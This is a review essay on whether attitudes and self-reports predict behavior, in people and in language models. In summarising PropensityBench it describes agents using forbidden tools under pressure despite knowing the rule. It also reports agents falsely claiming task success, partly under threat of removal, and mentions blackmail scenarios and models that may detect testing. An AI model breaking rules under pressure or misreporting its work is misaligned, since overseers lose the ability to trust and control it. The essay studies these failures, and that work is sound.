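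A larger weakness is that participants reported their own deeds. Someone who wants to look environmentally minded can exaggerate on both kinds of item, and saying that one cycles to work is much easier than doing it. The study therefore supports the idea that one disposition underlies many kinds of statement, but it doesn't show that the same disposition extends to observed behavior.

Campbell worried that his idea was circular. If researchers infer a person's attitude from what the person does, they can't then use the attitude to explain those same acts. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers should measure the attitude with one set of responses and use it to predict a different set. Using data from a survey of the 1984 American presidential election, they predicted how people later said they had voted from 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Knowing a person's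 position on the resulting scale raised the probability of correctly classifying them as a Reagan or Mondale voter from .58 to .87.

Voting is a favorable case for predicting actions from opinions, because the opinions and the vote concerned the same two candidates and marking a ballot takes little effort. A model with two attitudes, one toward each candidate, fit the data significantly better than a model with a single attitude for or against Reagan. But it barely improved the prediction of votes, from .87 to .88.

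Researchers also disagree about whether attitudes matter less when acts are hard. The formula implies that difficulty makes an act rarer for everyone but leaves it just as dependent on the person's disposition. In *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, Kaiser and Schultz (2009) compared this account with three rivals, using survey data from five studies. They report that in the pooled sample of 3,338 people, environmental attitude correlated with behavior at .54 whether the act was easy or hard. This excluded acts that fewer than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of people performed. An earlier review of 797 studies by Wallace and his colleagues found weaker correlations for acts that were both difficult and subject to social pressure. That review covers many more attitudes and behaviors, so it is a better guide to what happens outside environmental research.

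### Raising the pressure on language models

In ordinary conversation, a language model gives up nothing by saying kind things, and its developers have trained it to say them. Acting well can be harder when it means giving up the goal the user assigned. Under Campbell's formula, two models could therefore seem alike to most users in conversation but act very differently. Suppose condemning fraud has a difficulty of 0, and refusing to commit fraud when the task can't be finished honestly has a difficulty of 7. A model with a disposition of 4 condemns fraud 98 percent of the time but refuses to commit it only 5 percent of the time. A model with a disposition of 8 condemns it more than 99.9 percent of the time and refuses to commit it 73 percent of the time.

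*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents while making it steadily harder to do the right thing. The agents worked in simulated jobs involving computer security, biology, chemistry or AI systems that can copy and spread themselves. In each scenario, a model had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. In one scenario, the forbidden tool gave the agent access to log files by forcing the computer to grant it extra privileges.

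Whenever a model used the safe tool correctly, the tool returned an error with an explanation that the fault lay in the underlying system, not in the model's request. The model could therefore finish the task only by breaking the rule. If it declared that it was giving up, it still received the next message urging it to finish.

Each series had 12 of these messages, with the pressure increasing from one to the next. A series used one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model's own operation, offers of power, or assurances that oversight was weak. The deadlines in the time series shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders rose from automated systems to senior executives and board members. A run ended when the model used the forbidden tool or had resisted all 12 messages. Pairing each of the 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure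 gave 5,874 tasks.

Each score below is the percentage of tasks in which a model used the forbidden tool. For the last column, Sehwag and colleagues gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged.

| Model | No pressure messages | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
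| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. On average, they said no in more than 99 percent of scenarios. The question concerned the same tool in the same scenario, so vague wording can't explain the gap between what the models said and what they did. But the models had said only what was permitted, not what they would do. The result shows that knowing a rule only weakly predicts following it under pressure. It doesn't show how well a model's stated intentions would have predicted its choice.

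The pressure seems to have had a strong effect. In GPT-4o and the small model Qwen 3 8B, more than 90 percent of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. The most common explanation, when models gave one, was that the forbidden tool was necessary to complete the task. Another language model sorted these explanations, and they may not be the real causes of the models' behavior.

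All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic (2026) used simulations to look for misconduct in newer agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from six developers. One of the two broad kinds of failure it describes is a model acting on its own motives.

### What counts as a cost for a model

We can often tell what makes an action hard for a person without observing whether they do it. Walking to a mailbox takes effort, and turning a guest away in person is embarrassing. A language model doesn't get tired, and PropensityBench's companies were simulated, so the pressure consisted entirely of text. Sehwag and colleagues assume that an agent is motivated to complete its task. If so, failure is a loss for the agent in something like the human sense. The experiment shows that certain messages make the forbidden act more likely, but it can't show that the model experiences failure as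 a sacrifice.

That could be enough for Campbell's formula, which needs only a number for how hard an act is. But that number has to be roughly the same for everyone, and the PropensityBench scores don't fit this. Without pressure messages, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool about equally often, at 3.6 and 3.7 percent. If one disposition and a shared set of difficulties determined their behavior, they should also have scored similarly under pressure, but they scored 12.2 and 77.8 percent. In log-odds, pressure raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 1.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 4.5.

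Across the 12 models, scores without pressure still correlate at about .68 with scores under pressure. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a model that used the forbidden tool before the first message counts in both scores. Choosing a model by its score without pressure would usually work better than choosing at random, but it could also lead someone to pick Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did well without pressure and poorly under it.

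The effect of the tool's name is also hard to explain as the kind of cost people face. Giving the tool a harmless name made the task no easier and the consequences no better, yet it raised o4-mini's score from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. Sehwag and colleagues take this as a sign that some models avoid alarming words more than they avoid harm. People respond to euphemisms too, so this is not unique to language models. But if a change of wording counts as a change in cost, researchers can work out the cost only after seeing what each model does, so they can't use the formula to predict its behavior.

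Researchers can get around this problem by deliberately changing something that may make an action harder and observing the result. Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, gave six models routine office tasks that depended on another AI worker, which always declined to do its part. In one version, the models had no way to report that the task had failed. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 runs, and the other four models never did. When the researchers added an option to report failure, false reports fell to none in 30 runs for Grok and one in 30 for Gemini. Making honesty easier nearly eliminated these false reports, as Campbell's view would suggest, though adding a new option is a bigger change than making an existing one easier.

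Brazilek and colleagues also varied the stakes for the model. In the version without an honest way out, the instructions warned that the model would be taken off the account if the task failed. When the researchers removed this warning, Gemini's false reports fell to 5 in 30, while Grok's stayed at about the same level. A developer therefore can't assume that a pressure that leaves one agent honest will leave another honest.

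## Whether a model's self-description predicts its actions

The models in PropensityBench could almost always identify the forbidden tool as off limits, but nobody asked them what they would do. Other researchers have a model answer a questionnaire about its own traits, values or habits, then give it a task and check whether its behavior matches its answers. If the answers matched the behavior, developers could replace some expensive behavioral tests with a cheap questionnaire.

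### Personality questionnaires

*The Personality Illusion* gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questionnaires written for people. One covers the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness includes politeness, compassion and willingness to go along with others. The other covers self-regulation, or how well someone controls impulses and keeps to goals. Each model answered every question 27 times, under three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and three settings for how random its replies were.

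The researchers also tested six smaller models before and after post-training. Post-training reduced the variation in their answers by 40 percent on the Big Five and 45 percent on self-regulation. The post-trained models' self-reports showed more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism. Their traits also correlated much as they do in people, with higher self-regulation accompanying higher conscientiousness. Someone who saw only the questionnaires could reasonably have concluded that these models had personalities.

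The researchers then gave the 12 models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, and more cards meant more risk. In a test of social bias, it paired terms for social groups, such as typically white or Black names, with good or bad words. To measure sycophancy, here the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after reading that a user disagreed. To measure honesty, they had it answer factual questions and rate its confidence, then rate it again on review. They checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings differed.

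Research on people suggests which way the link between a trait and a task should run for most pairs. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. In the models, about 24 percent of these links were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50 percent by chance. Qwen3 235B reached 82 percent, but none of the other 11 models clearly beat chance.

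Persona prompts changed what the models said about themselves much more than what they did. Models told to be an agreeable character rated themselves far more agreeable but were hardly more likely to give in to a user, although one of three ways of writing the persona had a small effect. The researchers also tested how well each score, taken alone, predicted whether the persona was present. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (a log-odds coefficient of 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by about 1.03. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed how the models described themselves but not how they played the card game.

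One objection to the questionnaire results is that broad personality traits also poorly predict what people do on a single occasion. In people, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a particular act rarely exceeds .20. By the principle of compatibility, a general statement about being cautious is a poor match for the number of cards someone turns over in one game. Questionnaires written for people may also miss how models differ from each other. So the study could have found a weakness in the questionnaires rather than in the models' self-descriptions.

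### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras dealt with the second part of this objection by building a questionnaire from known behaviors of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The questionnaire had 300 items, and 25 models from 17 developers answered each one 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras treated as traits. Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference is keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgment. Guardedness is being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests. Boldness is being original and opinionated. Verbosity is padding a reply with preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help.

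To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from all 25 models. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The correlations below are across the 25 models, so a high value in the first column would mean that models that described themselves as having more of a trait also showed more of it in their replies.

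| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The second column shows that the models differed in ways that raters could see. Raters' inconsistency limited how high the correlations in the first column could be, but Contreras estimates that limit at .55 to .78, well above what the self-reports reached. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. Human and machine raters agreed about it more than about any other trait, yet the models' self-reports correlated slightly negatively with the ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

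The correlation for verbosity was .40, about as high as the correlation between attitudes and behavior usually is in people. But with 25 models, the true value could lie between −.18 and .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming the result would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also almost unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (.12). It seems instead to have predicted whether readers thought a reply contained unrequested material.

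This is a fairer test than comparing a trait with a single act, since Contreras compared general self-descriptions with an average over many replies. It still rests on only 20 requests, with just four especially suited to revealing each trait. Another result casts doubt on the self-reports themselves. Contreras also asked about the same tendencies using scenarios with four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions, with an average correlation of −.07. If a model's account of its own caution depends on how the question is asked, it is hard to see how that account could predict the model's actions.

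On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with human ratings of the same behavior. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against the language models' ratings would have thought it worked. But the difference between the two correlations was barely significant, and it's one of several that Contreras could have tested.

Other comparisons between models give mixed results. Zhao and colleagues derived traits from records of agents at work and found that these correlated with Big Five self-reports at an average of only .11 in absolute value. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their own altruism on 15 items and then choose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as keeping $100 or donating it. The correlation was .36, close to the human average, but the sample was again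 too small to rule out a correlation of zero.

Andric puts more weight on the finding that models claimed to be 77.5 percent altruistic but chose the generous option only 65.6 percent of the time. I would not conclude much from this 12-point difference.

The 77.5 percent figure is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage. A model that rates itself 5.65 is not claiming to be generous in 77.5 percent of its choices. The models were also advising a friend and answering with a single letter, so they gave up nothing by being generous.

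### Questions about the act itself

The other part of the objection was that broad traits are a poor match for particular acts. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this objection with the same four kinds of task as *The Personality Illusion*, which several of them had also worked on. They kept the Big Five for comparison and added questions based on the theory of planned behavior. A Big Five item has a model say whether it is cautious, while the matching new item named the card game and read "I intend to flip cards carefully".

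Each of the 11 models did each task in 54 runs, which differed in the system prompt, the randomness settings and the approach to the task that the questions were about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Kocielnik and colleagues computed the correlations separately for each model, across its runs. A high correlation means that a model played more carefully in the runs where it stated a stronger intention to be careful, not that models claiming more caution than others are more cautious. This is like asking one person every morning how carefully she means to drive, then comparing her answers with her driving on each day.

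In one version, the questions and the task came in the same session, so the model's answers were still in its context when it acted. In the other, the task came in a new session with the same settings but nothing from the questionnaire.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence in answers) | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
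| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

In the same session, answers to the matched questions correlated with behavior at about .40 on average across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07 on those tasks. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three gave a significant Big Five correlation, no more than chance would produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The objection to broad questionnaires was therefore largely correct, and *The Personality Illusion* had used a kind of question that was very unlikely to predict behavior.

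Kocielnik and colleagues excluded the implicit bias task from their average of .40; including it lowers the average to .25. They did so because such tests are designed to get around a person's intentions, and because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That is a reasonable basis for treating the task separately, but anyone who relied on the models' statements would still have been misled, because the stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were.

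They also compare the .40 with the average correlation of .47 between intentions and behavior in people. But the human studies are closer to the version with separate sessions, because people usually state an intention and act on it later, up to two years later for the women in Davidson and Jaccard's study. In separate sessions, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from .75 in the same session to .65 in separate sessions, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3 235B, which had been almost as coherent as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same session, fell from .72 to −.14.

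### Why answers and acts agreed

Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for the agreement they found. One is that a model's earlier answers, like everything else in a session, influence what it writes next. They found that models asked to evaluate a way of acting tend to adopt it without being told to. A model that has just answered questions about deferring to others when uncertain may then defer to the next user who disagrees with it.

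The evidence comes from comparing each model's behavior with and without the questionnaire in view. Behavior on the implicit bias task was nearly identical in the two versions, with a correlation of .98. The correlation was .45 for honesty and −.02 for sycophancy. The models' answers to the sycophancy questions were fairly consistent between versions (.59), so the change was in their behavior. Having the questionnaire in view had produced much of the apparent agreement between the models' answers and their behavior. An auditor who asks a model whether it gives in to users, and then tests it in the same conversation, could trust its answers far too much.

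The other explanation is that training gives a model a tendency that affects both how it describes itself and how it acts, so the two can agree even when its earlier answers aren't in its context. Kocielnik and colleagues think this accounts for the .53 on honesty, though they call the conclusion provisional because the task's design ruled out one of their checks. They also apply this explanation to implicit bias, where training seems to have taught models to criticize stereotypes in their answers without removing the bias.

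Training can't be the whole explanation, because a model's training was the same in all 54 of its runs. Something that varied between runs, such as the wording of the system prompt, must have affected both the answers and the acts. Training may have determined how the model reacted to that wording. On this reading, the .53 shows that changes in the instructions had related effects on what a model said and did, but not that the model has a lasting trait of honesty.

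The task also covers only a narrow part of honesty, namely whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and how that confidence changes on review. A model could do well on both and still tell a manager that a failed job had succeeded, as Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when they had no way to report failure.

Kocielnik and colleagues add that models with different self-reports behave differently, which would make matched questions useful for choosing between models. Contreras found almost no such relationship across more than twice as many models, though with broader questions. Nobody has yet settled this by giving matched questions to many models and testing them in separate sessions.

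### Telling a model who it is

Kocielnik and colleagues used persona prompts, based on 30 character descriptions, to give models the same identity in every session. The personas made self-descriptions more consistent from one session to the next in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that lacked a positive correlation between self-descriptions and actions in separate sessions gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. A company that gives its assistant a careful persona may therefore get one that consistently describes itself as careful but acts no more carefully than before.

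A different kind of persona had a large effect on behavior. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play a foraging game with nine locations, where moving farther out brought more reward and a greater chance of predator attack. Their personas stated an attitude toward risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The model chose an average location of 3.11 with the cautious persona, 4.45 with the neutral one and 7.18 with the bold one. Predators caught it in about 15, 27 and 58 percent of turns, respectively.

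The results probably differ because the personas were worded differently. *The Personality Illusion* used words for general traits, while Okada and colleagues described the tendency that the game measured and kept the description in view as the model played. Their persona therefore worked much like an instruction to take risks. Their result shows that a model can act on a stated attitude, but it covers only one model, which was also one of the two that stayed coherent in separate sessions. It gives no reason to expect a model's unprompted account of itself to be accurate.

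### Values and choices

People often judge an AI system by the values it says it holds, which are broader than intentions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared stated values with choices in both models and people. Ten models and 47 people filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, achievement and power.

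The researchers based the choices on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a separated mother objects that her son's father is taking the boy to meet a new girlfriend without consulting her. Two language models wrote a possible action for each value, and the researchers arranged the actions into questions with four options. In the mother's case, one option was to insist on being consulted in future, and another was to propose a meeting to clarify the parents' agreement. The researchers measured how far someone acted on a value by how often they picked the action written for it.

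Across the ten values, the correlation between what the models endorsed and what they chose was .32, compared with .41 for people. With only ten values, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study gives little reason to think that models' endorsements predict their choices less well than people's do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports a similar gap in choices with uncertain outcomes, where preferences inferred from a model's choices described its actions substantially better than the preferences it stated.

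The ten models also made nearly the same choices as one another, with correlations of .99 or 1.00 for every pair, compared with −.79 to .98 for pairs of people. Their professed values would therefore be little help in choosing among them, because their conduct barely differed. Part of this uniformity may come from how the options were written. An action meant to express power may be bad advice in most family disputes, and any sensible adviser would avoid it whatever they thought about power in general.

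Huang and colleagues also gave four models a value and asked for the option that best expressed it. The models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers told the models to be a person who held the value, accuracy fell, by as much as 6.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. This drop is small, and the models still usually picked the action that fit, though Huang and colleagues call it resistance to role-play. In all of these tests, the models selected actions from a list and did not have to carry them out.

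### Everyday agent work

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models reported about themselves with what they did as agents. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each carried out 86 everyday tasks three times, for 4,644 runs. The agents could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. The researchers had used a separate set of tasks to identify which habits to look for. In one of those tasks, a parent wanted to limit a child's time on a tablet. Claude asked what device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

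The researchers described such differences on 23 scales, which cover behaviors such as when an agent asks questions, whether it states its assumptions, and what it does when a user's requirements conflict. Another language model read each run and classified the behavior. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators in about 84 percent of the cases the researchers checked. Each model's habits were stable enough to compare with its self-description. When the researchers built a profile of a model from half of the tasks, the closest profile from the other half belonged to the same model 90 percent of the time.

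Fourteen of the models then answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behavior on each of 23 scales, ten times per question. On average, the answer a model gave most often matched its most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the scales, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as random guessing, at 34.8 percent.

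This was a fairly easy test, because the questions were about particular habits and most of the answers weren't embarrassing. A user who relied on an agent's description of how it works would still be wrong about half the time. Instructions didn't reliably change the habits either. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behavior on each scale, the average frequency of those behaviors rose from 3.6 to 23.0 percent. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5 to 98.4 percent, but the requested way of handling missing information rose only from 1.6 to 11.6 percent.

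### Self-descriptions that would fit any model

A model can beat random guessing about its own behavior without knowing anything specific about itself. If most agents tend to state their assumptions, for example, a model can describe itself correctly by saying what agents usually do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) therefore tests whether a model predicts its own behavior better than it predicts the behavior of AI systems in general.

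The researchers used 12 model configurations and nine behavioral tests, including tests of sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each test had many situations. For sycophancy, each situation was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each situation. The correlations measure how well the predictions identified the situations where the model misbehaved more or, in one test, answered more questions correctly.

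| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | .19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | .24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, given the exact items | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact items | .35 |
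| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behavior at least as well as asking about the model itself. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the fit was .27 for its own behavior and .25 for the others'. A model's answers may therefore reflect knowledge of how AI agents generally behave, but they contain little information specific to that model.

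The average score of .04 is low partly because some models predicted that they would never show a behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted a rate of zero for sycophancy in every situation. Such predictions score zero because they don't distinguish between situations. When the researchers instead asked models which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behavior, the average rose to .22, so the direct answers had understated how well the models could distinguish between situations.

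The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers were more flattering. From a description, they predicted rates of harmful behavior for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 42 points below their actual rates.

Three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved on the smaller models' self-reports by only .02, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a modest gain. Giving a model its own record helped, but Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the same record (.28, compared with .19), so the useful information was in the record. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at the predictions they had practiced, but the training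 changed how they behaved, so their self-reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. This could also explain two earlier results. Much of AgentHabit's 50.9 percent may come from knowledge of what agents usually do, which Song and colleagues did not test separately. And the language models that graded responsiveness for Contreras may have agreed with the self-reports because both drew on the same idea of a good assistant. Neither study can confirm this explanation, but it fits the results better than the idea that models know themselves in detail and hide it.

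### Rare and high-stakes acts

Most of these tasks gave the models no opportunity to do serious harm. Andric had them choose from lists, as did Huang and colleagues. Contreras collected ordinary chat replies, and AgentHabit recorded differences in working style that some users would like and others wouldn't. Kocielnik and colleagues used short tasks without tools and warn that longer agent work may give different results.

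Blandfort and Pawar came closest to testing high-stakes conduct. One of their nine tests used staged scenarios of the kind in which agents have resorted to blackmail. In that test, self-reports correlated with behavior at .19. The model's behavior in newly invented scenarios of the same type was a much better predictor, at .56, although that method averaged only .14 across all nine tests. Several of the newest models misbehaved so rarely in the agent tests that there was no variation to predict, so the researchers excluded those results. Those models may have been safer, or they may have detected that they were being tested, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

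Every design described here can miss rare acts. An agent that commits fraud in one job out of a thousand would have a 77 percent chance (0.999^258) of never doing so in the 258 runs that AgentHabit collected from each model. Its recorded behavior would then look the same as that of an agent that never commits fraud, so the study could not show whether self-reports predict the difference between them.

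The self-reports would probably look alike too. An agent that commits fraud once in a thousand jobs could truthfully say that it almost never does, and models tend to deny harmful behavior even when it is common. Where developers can't measure an act directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a closely similar model or asking the model about capable AI agents in general, because that answer is less biased than a self-report and no less informative. Such an answer may help a developer guess which situations are dangerous for agents as a group, but it can't show which of two agents would commit fraud when both say they never would.

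## How consistent people and models are across situations

Someone who can't trust a model's description of itself can look at its past behavior instead, but that behavior may come from different kinds of situations than the one that matters. In the 1920s, psychologists made their first large attempt to measure how consistently people behave across situations, in a study of honesty in children.

### Honesty in schoolchildren

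Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. Julius Maller, a psychologist who worked with them, called it one of the most extensive studies of how to measure character. *Studies in the nature of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928) began with deceit. The project also tested what children knew about right and wrong. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May compared this knowledge with how the children behaved.

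The researchers gave thousands of children chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed nobody would find out. For example, children marked their own schoolwork or reported their own athletic results, and the researchers could tell afterwards who had been dishonest.

Circumstances affected how children behaved. Time magazine reported that in May's tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, 3 percent cheated even when teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible. When teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. To find out whether some children were generally more honest than others, the researchers also had to compare the same children on different tests.

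Hartshorne and May found that the correlation between different tests of honesty averaged about .23. In the binomial effect size display, about 61 of the 100 more honest children on one test would also be among the more honest on another, compared with 39 of the 100 less honest children. A teacher who caught a child copying in class had therefore learned rather little about whether the child would steal. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

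Theodore Newcomb got an even lower figure for sociability in 1929. He studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp and recorded daily details such as how much each boy talked at meals and how much time he spent alone. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the average correlation between situations was about .14. The result shocked Newcomb, and he eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

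Correlations this low have two possible explanations. Children may have hardly any general tendency to be honest or outgoing, or they may have one that a single observation measures badly. A boy who usually cheats may happen to know the answers that day, and one who has never cheated before may panic and cheat. Much of the later argument about personality was over which explanation is right.

### What Mischel did and did not deny

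Mischel reviewed this research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. His ceiling of about .30 applied both to correlations between personality test scores and behavior and to correlations between behavior in different situations. People often confuse the two. A questionnaire could fail to predict behavior because people describe themselves inaccurately, even if their behavior were perfectly consistent. The honesty tests avoid this problem because they compare what people do in one situation with what they do in another.

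Mischel objected to describing people only in broad terms such as "conscientious" or "sociable", without mentioning situations. He called such traits "excessively crude, gross units" for describing how finely people distinguish between one situation and the next. Many readers thought he had said that personality doesn't exist. He recalls a student telling him that a state licensing examination for psychologists gave his name as the correct answer to a question asking which psychologist does not believe in personality.

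Mischel denied that people who show more of a trait than others in one situation will reliably do so in most other situations. He accepted that some people are more sociable or punctual than others overall, and that behavior can be stable when similar situations recur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry, even the most aggressive critics of personality research do not deny that traits exist. The dispute is over how to describe the differences between people.

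Mischel also thought that some inconsistency was a sign of good sense, because acting well often requires noticing what has changed. A person who jokes at a party and keeps quiet at a funeral is inconsistent but sensible. This defense works less well for honesty. A child who cheats only when the teacher has left is also noticing a relevant change, but few people would call that good character.

Some of Mischel's followers argued that if personality explains so little, situations must explain most of behavior. This doesn't follow, because the variation a trait leaves unexplained also includes chance and measurement error. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer measured the effects of situations directly by converting results from well-known experiments on attitude change, helping and obedience into correlations. They got values between .36 and .42, ignoring sign. According to the W. W. Norton chapter,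 a later review put the typical effect in social psychology experiments at only .21. These comparisons show that a correlation of .30 is not unusually small for psychology. They can't show whether people or situations matter more in general, because an experiment's effect depends on how different the researchers make its conditions.

Experts describe correlations of this size in opposite ways. Funder expects the most talkative guest at a party to be the most talkative person in a queue too. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), says that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. The arithmetic partly supports both. If talkativeness has a bell-shaped distribution and correlates at .30 to .40 between two settings, the more talkative of two randomly chosen party guests will also talk more in the other setting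 about 60 to 63 percent of the time. But in a group of 20, the most talkative person in one setting will usually not be the most talkative in the other. Similarly, a model's record is a more reliable guide for a buyer choosing between two models than for one who expects the best of 20 to stay the best.

### Epstein's reply

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers had relied too heavily on single acts. One question is a poor test of a student's mathematics, because the student might misread it or guess. A single act likewise depends on sleep, mood, interruptions and luck. Epstein proposed aggregation, or averaging many observations so that these effects cancel out.

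The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose that researchers have scored many acts for each person, that each act has a variance of 1, and that any two acts correlate at r. The variance of an act then has two parts. Lasting differences between people account for r, and everything peculiar to the occasion accounts for 1 − r. When researchers average n acts, the lasting part stays at r, but the other part shrinks to (1 − r)/n. Two averages, each of n different acts, have only the lasting part in common, so their correlation is

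r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at .20, two averages of 20 acts each correlate at 4/4.8, or .83. This follows from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910. Psychologists already used it to judge how reliable a test is, and Epstein applied it to behavior.

Applied to the older studies, the formula predicts much higher correlations when tests or situations are combined. With a correlation of .23 between single tests of honesty, two sets of nine tests should correlate at .73. With Newcomb's correlation of .14, two sets of 21 situations should correlate at .77. A child's behavior on one honesty test was a poor predictor of behavior on the next, but the same data were compatible with a fairly dependable ranking of children by overall honesty.

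Epstein also had evidence of this pattern in real behavior. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports that, in several areas of behavior and experience, his measurements became more reliable as he averaged them over more occasions. It also reports James Jaccard's 1974 finding that such averages were much easier to predict than single responses.

### Predicting one further act

Averaging works less well when the thing to predict is a single act. A longer record gives a better estimate of a person's general tendency, but it can't remove the accidents that will affect the act still to come. The correlation between an average of n acts and one further act is

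r / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = .20 and n = 20, this gives .41. As n grows, the second term under the root shrinks toward zero and the correlation rises toward its upper limit of √r, which here is about .45.

| Acts in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation between an average and one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |
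| Unlimited | 1.00 | .45 |

The correlation between a person's record and one further act doubles over the first 20 observations and rises by only .03 over the next 80. Under the binomial effect size display, a correlation of .41 means that about 70 of 100 people with better records would do better than average on the next occasion, compared with 30 of 100 with worse records. A long good record therefore predicts a person's average behavior well but is a poor predictor of a single critical act.

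Funder would reply that people usually want to know how someone behaves on average. He argues that a person choosing a roommate or an employee needs to know how the candidate will act across many situations, and that what happens at one moment will always depend on the details. The same is true of most uses of an AI system. A company that runs an agent on thousands of routine jobs can tolerate some bad runs if the overall results are good, but not if a single run could empty its bank account.

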